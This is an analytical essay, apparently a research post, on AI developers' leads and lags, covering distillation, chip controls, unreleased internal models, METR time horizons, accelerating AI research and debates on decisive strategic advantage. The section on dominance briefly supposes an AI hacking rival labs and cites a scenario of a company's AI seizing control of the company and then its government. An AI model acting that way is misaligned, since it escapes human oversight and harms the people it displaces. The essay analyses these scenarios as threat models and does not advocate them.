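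| Claude Opus 4.6 (155.28) | Same day | 0.5 months | First, February 2026 | 0.17 points short in April 2026 |

The lags for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic average about two months. Anthropic's six-month lag would have been less than four months if its November 2025 model had scored 0.11 points higher. All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but the lead clearly changed hands several times within a year, and none of the three held it long enough to leave the other two behind.

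### Kimi K3 and the dispute over distillation

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot had published. K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. On tests that Moonshot chose, K3 had therefore passed one leading American model and roughly matched another, but was still behind the best.

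About a week later, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to Egypt Independent. Moonshot denied it and told Chinese media that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, Calcalist reported. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reported that Kratsios had also suggested Moonshot got round American chip controls, and that the Commerce Department was investigating Chinese firms.

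Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the American position as supporting open-weight models but opposing this kind of copying. China's Commerce Ministry responded that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Both explanations of K3 could be partly true. Distillation can improve a model late in its training, but Moonshot would still have needed to build and run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. What happened when American companies made distillation harder is better evidence that it saves time.

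### What slows followers down

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the model was late partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. A new chip rule could delay the release into 2027. Chinese developers had been renting advanced American chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them, and since 19 November the United States has required licences aimed at restricting this. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the safeguards and the licence rule as together squeezing methods the companies had long relied on.

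Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. If each model is five months behind the leaders when it comes out, a six-month interval lets the lag grow to eleven months before the next release, for an average of eight. A twelve-month interval lets it grow to seventeen, for an average of eleven. Moonshot's average lag would rise by three months even if each new model came as close to the leaders as before. China's overall lag would rise less if other Chinese companies released good models in between, though the same rule may delay them too.

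Followers seem to need much less computing power than leaders to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly one eighty-sixth as much, for Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher less than seven months later. Epoch AI calls the Grok figure speculative, and neither figure includes earlier experiments. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that chip controls delay followers more than they stop them.

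Secrecy slows all rivals, including American ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rivals could use the confidential details to speed up their own work, so it evidently thinks it knows useful things that they don't.

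### Models that stay inside the company

All the lags above compare models that outsiders could test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) reported in November 2026 that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some people at the companies and in the wider research community were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

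If a leader has a model for *a* months before releasing it and a follower has its own for *b* months, the gap between their laboratories is the public lag plus *a* minus *b*. For example, if the public lag is four months, and the leader waits five months and the follower one, the laboratory gap is eight months. Outsiders seldom know *a* or *b*. OpenAI released o3 four months after announcing it, which suggests that *a* can be as large as the public lag. If a leader stops releasing its best models, public lags will no longer show how far ahead it is.

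Keeping a model internal also closes some of the routes by which followers catch up. Rivals can't distil a model they can't query, but they can still hire people who worked on it, and they may hear what it can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Every other developer learned from the proof that such a model was possible, as DeepSeek had learned from o1-preview, though the proof gave fewer hints about how to build one.

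Outsiders have started to get some information from inside AI laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help outsiders judge how fast a laboratory is moving, but not how far ahead of another it is.

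Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, might show that more directly. OpenAI published its own trend in November 2026. A month later, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two companies' curves are comparable only if both companies measure loss on the same text. The curves also leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that was decisive for o1 and R1.

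### What algorithmic progress means for leaks

A developer can be ahead because it has better algorithms or because it has bigger computers. A better algorithm is information, so employees can take it to a rival or share it in conversation, as minimill engineers did with their know-how, which isn't possible with a data centre. The more a lead depends on algorithms, the more of it rivals can learn this way, and the less chip controls protect it. Moonshot matched Grok 4 with far less computing power, which suggests that better algorithms can make up for a lot of hardware, though distillation may have helped too.

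How much leaks probably depends on what the progress consists of. If it comes from thousands of small improvements, as Hanson expected of most tools, a departing researcher knows only some of them. The follower must also test what it hears, which takes computers. The main idea behind o1 was simple enough for DeepSeek to reproduce in about four months with few details from OpenAI. A long list of small improvements, each useful only alongside the others, would be much harder to work out from an announcement.

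## When a lead of months could still be decisive

Two AI developers can stay six months apart for years while the difference in what their models can do keeps growing. A lead in time is the follower's catch-up lag, while a lead in capability is how much better the leader's AI is today. If capability doubles every D months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

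A decisive lead is an advantage large enough that its holder could dominate all its rivals if it chose to. Whether a lead of a few months can be decisive depends heavily on how quickly capability doubles. With a six-month lead, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles once a year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

| What grows | Doubling time (D) | Lag (L) | Leader's advantage |
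|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, at 3 percent a year | 23 years | 1 year | 1.03 times |
| AI time horizon | 3.6 months | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| AI time horizon | 3.6 months | 6 months | 3.2 times |
| AI time horizon | 3.6 months | 12 months | 10 times |
| AI ability in a foom | 1 hour | 1 day | 17 million times |

The top row describes an ordinary economy, where a country one year ahead of its neighbour produces 3 percent more per worker. The bottom row uses the hourly doubling that Hanson found hard to believe in 2008.

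### What a time horizon measures

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI model, METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not how long the AI works.

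METR's first dataset showed the time horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If a follower stayed one year behind, the leader's horizon would therefore have gone from 3.3 times the follower's to 10 times. At the faster rate, the average two-month gap between the leading American laboratories corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5, and an eight-month gap to 4.7.

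These factors are fairly robust as ratios of horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put the one-year factor between 8 and 13. The horizons were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if that error shifted every model's horizon by the same factor, it would cancel out of the ratio.

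Interpreting the ratio is much harder. The best public models in November 2026 had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so a follower six months behind would have a horizon of about eight and a half hours. The two models might be almost equally useful for a job made of two-hour pieces. But if a job takes a professional three days and can't be split, the leader might succeed fairly often and the follower rarely. The leader isn't 3.2 times as powerful in either case, and Lewis's point that no measure of AI capability has equal steps applies here too.

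METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, since they are self-contained and a computer can mark them. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. When METR had models design new evaluations for its researchers, the staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

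Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. At 80 percent reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A constant multiple would not affect the ratio between leader and follower. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that is right, D is longer for real research than for benchmark tasks, and a lead of a few months gives a smaller advantage in research than the table shows.

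### When AI speeds up the research

D may also shrink because AI does more of the research. Suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough that the leader makes ten months of progress every month, and a follower reaches the same point six months later. By then the leader is ahead by what would have been five years of progress at the old pace. If capability used to double every seven months, it now doubles every three weeks, and a six-month lead makes the leader about 380 times as capable as the follower, up from 1.8 times.

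The gap is smaller if the follower speeds up too. If it had run at five times the old pace during those six months, it would have ended them 36 months behind instead of 60. Theft can shrink the gap further, depending on what the follower can do with what it steals. Suppose it steals everything the leader has after three months. If it can also speed up tenfold at once, the gap closes. If it lacks the computers to do so, it continues at the old pace and is 27 months behind three months later.

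Secrecy widens the gap. If the follower had been relying on leaks and now needs nine months to reach the point where its own research speeds up, the gap grows to 90 months of progress at the old pace. Concentrated computing power can make the gap permanent. A follower that reaches that point on time but has only enough computing power for a fivefold speed-up falls behind by another five months of old-pace progress every month.

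METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automated research compresses many years of progress into months. The speed-up measured so far is much smaller than tenfold. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other laboratories' models.

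Researchers can work ten times faster without the company's AI improving ten times faster, because capability depends on training compute as well as on better algorithms. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), algorithmic progress must speed up about 2.5 to 3 times to double the overall pace through algorithms alone. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

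Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so algorithms that improve two to three times faster require labour that is about four to nine times faster. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that doubling the pace now requires researchers to work about ten times faster, which is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report.

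Cotra modelled only one company's pace, but that pace implies a gap between two companies if the follower retraces the leader's path six months later. The gap would be a modest 12 months of progress at the old pace instead of 60, or a little over eight months with METR's lower multiplier of 1.4.

They would not stay modest if the acceleration compounded, as Cotra thinks it might. Suppose the leader moves at twice the old pace for six months, four times the old pace for the next six, and eight times for the six after that. A follower that is always six months late would trail by 12 months of old-pace progress after the first period, 24 after the second and 48 after the third. Diminishing returns work against this, because AI's help has to keep growing to hold the pace steady. Nobody yet has the data to say which effect will be stronger.

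### Whether the leader can keep its lead

Yudkowsky returned to the question of local growth in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked why, if knowledge makes it easier to find more knowledge, the leading country doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the second. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders, so a country that is behind can easily import what others have discovered. Whether an AI takeoff is local or distributed therefore depends a great deal on how easily one project's improvements can pass to another, a point on which Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed.

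In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects. If the takeoff lasts days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together and none is likely to get a decisive lead. A takeoff of months or a few years could go either way.

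To judge the usual gap between rivals, Bostrom looked at how many years apart countries built nuclear weapons and rockets. Those gaps are far longer than the ones between AI developers today. If the second laboratory were two months behind, it would begin a year-long takeoff when the first was only a sixth of the way through its own. By Bostrom's reasoning, the measured lags make a decisive lead less likely, unless the takeoff is very fast or the leader has a much better model that it hasn't released.

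Hanson raised a more basic objection in "I Still Don't Get Foom", a 2014 post on Overcoming Bias. He asked how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could get better at improving software than everyone else put together. He thought intelligence comes from thousands of good modules, with no single place to improve it, and he compared the fear of one all-powerful AI to a medieval blacksmith's hope of forging "an industry" and waving it about in the town square. He also thought feedback from better software would help outsiders nearly as much as the project itself, and that a project that isolated itself would give up the revenue it needed to grow.

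A project can pull ahead of every rival while making only a small share of all discoveries, if it keeps its own secret and the others publish theirs. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a model in which projects choose whether to publish or hoard their discoveries. Suppose there are ten projects. The leader makes 12 discoveries a year and publishes none, while the other nine make 10 each and publish eight. The leader ends the year with 84 new ideas, its own 12 and 72 from the rest, and each rival has 74. The leader gains ten ideas on each rival, although it made only 12 of the year's 102 discoveries. If the others stop publishing, it gains two.

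Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued that since industrialization, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. A single warship of a new type could defeat whole fleets of the old type, and he thought the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expected the arrival of advanced AI to be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Some people inferred from this that no single project would dominate, but Kokotajlo replied that if everything runs that much faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

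He considered such leads quite common and thought an AI project could hold one. Leaks would not speed up as much as the research, because spies and employees who leak would still be human. Investors already let AI companies lose money for years, so the leader could afford not to sell its best work. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would be able to take over the world, even if Christiano was right about the speed.

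Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this and corrected it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage", his and Bostrom's name for a decisive lead). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the example of the ten projects, a rival that gains 74 ideas a year needs seven weeks to gain as many as the leader's extra ten. If all ten projects speed up tenfold, the leader still has ten extra ideas, but a rival can gain that many in five days.

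A general speed-up divides D by ten, and if the leader's hoard stays fixed, it divides L by ten as well. L/D doesn't change, so neither does the leader's advantage in capability. The advantage grows very large only if L holds steady while D falls, as in the 60-month example. For that, the leader must make most of its progress itself. Kokotajlo compared a leader that makes only a tenth of its own progress to a car pushed mainly by a wind that also blows on the car behind.

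This correction seems right to me as a piece of arithmetic, and it removes the main support for the 2019 post.

Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably get a decisive lead. A commenter suggested that leaks and spying depend on social habits that change slowly, so a leader might hoard more ideas as research sped up. Kokotajlo agreed, but was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

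Hanson's argument in later posts depends on how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning whether it comes in a few large pieces or many small ones. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that a team might get far ahead by finding one big lump, but he expected AI, like most technology, to advance in small pieces. His 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services?* is about lumpy tasks instead of lumpy innovation. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that many narrow AI services, often from separate firms, could do the work that people imagined a single general agent doing. Critics answered that one system trained to do everything usually beats an assembly of parts. Hanson thought they were repeating Marx's mistake of expecting each industry to end up with one giant firm.

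The critics now look right about how many kinds of task one model can do, since a general-purpose model can write code, prove theorems and answer letters. But several companies have such models, so this isn't evidence that innovation is lumpy. In *Foom Update*, Hanson observed that the best AI systems were not much better than the second and third best, and that they had done "basically zero" self-improvement. The first observation still fits the public models. The second is out of date if METR is right about Anthropic, although METR measured a company's staff and AI improving the next model together, which falls short of a single AI rewriting itself.

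### From better AI to dominance

Even a very large advantage in capability does not immediately give its holder control over others. The Germany of 1939 would have had trouble conquering the world of 1910 once its tanks needed fuel and spare parts that the industry of 1910 could not supply. An AI developer months ahead of its rivals may have designs for better weapons or cheaper goods, but it still needs factories, materials and people willing to build them.

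Slow construction doesn't necessarily cancel a lead. If a new weapon takes 18 months to build and the follower gets the design six months late, the leader still has the weapon six months earlier. But the leader has to keep its lead for those 18 months, while suppliers talk and satellites photograph the building site. A follower with more factories can also finish first. The United States had atomic bombs four years before the Soviet Union, but it had few at first and did not use the interval to dominate the world.

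Some uses of AI need little construction. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser quotes, Hanson described a local explosion in which one team's AI becomes better than the rest of the world at innovation or at theft. An AI that could break into rivals' computers while protecting its own would make leaks flow mostly towards the leader. That possibility weakens Hanson's general argument, in which leaks help followers.

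A company that sells its best model earns money for more computers but makes it easier for rivals to catch up, while one that keeps the model to itself has to rely on investors' money. Economic dominance might not require a better model. *A plausible AI economic scenario* describes a world where everyone can use superhuman AI and a few "superstar firms" still dominate their industries because they are better at deploying it on a large scale. In that world, a developer a few months behind could still come to dominate if it had more customers and better distribution.

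States can tax, regulate or seize a company on their own territory, so a private developer would need much more than a technical lead to dominate the world. Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war "handily", and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress sped up, but he did not think a company could do the same. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking control of its government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, probably after its own AI had taken control of the company.

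Rival states would also respond. They could steal the leader's models, restrict its supply of chips, threaten its data centres or pool their research. Kokotajlo thought that a research coalition would be harder to run than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be another project that could gain a decisive lead.

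Kokotajlo has since helped write "AI 2040", a plan for delaying superintelligence. As Lawfare describes it, the United States and China would become extremely open about their AI research to avoid a race. Each country would then learn early if the other's research was speeding up, but would still need enough computers to keep pace.
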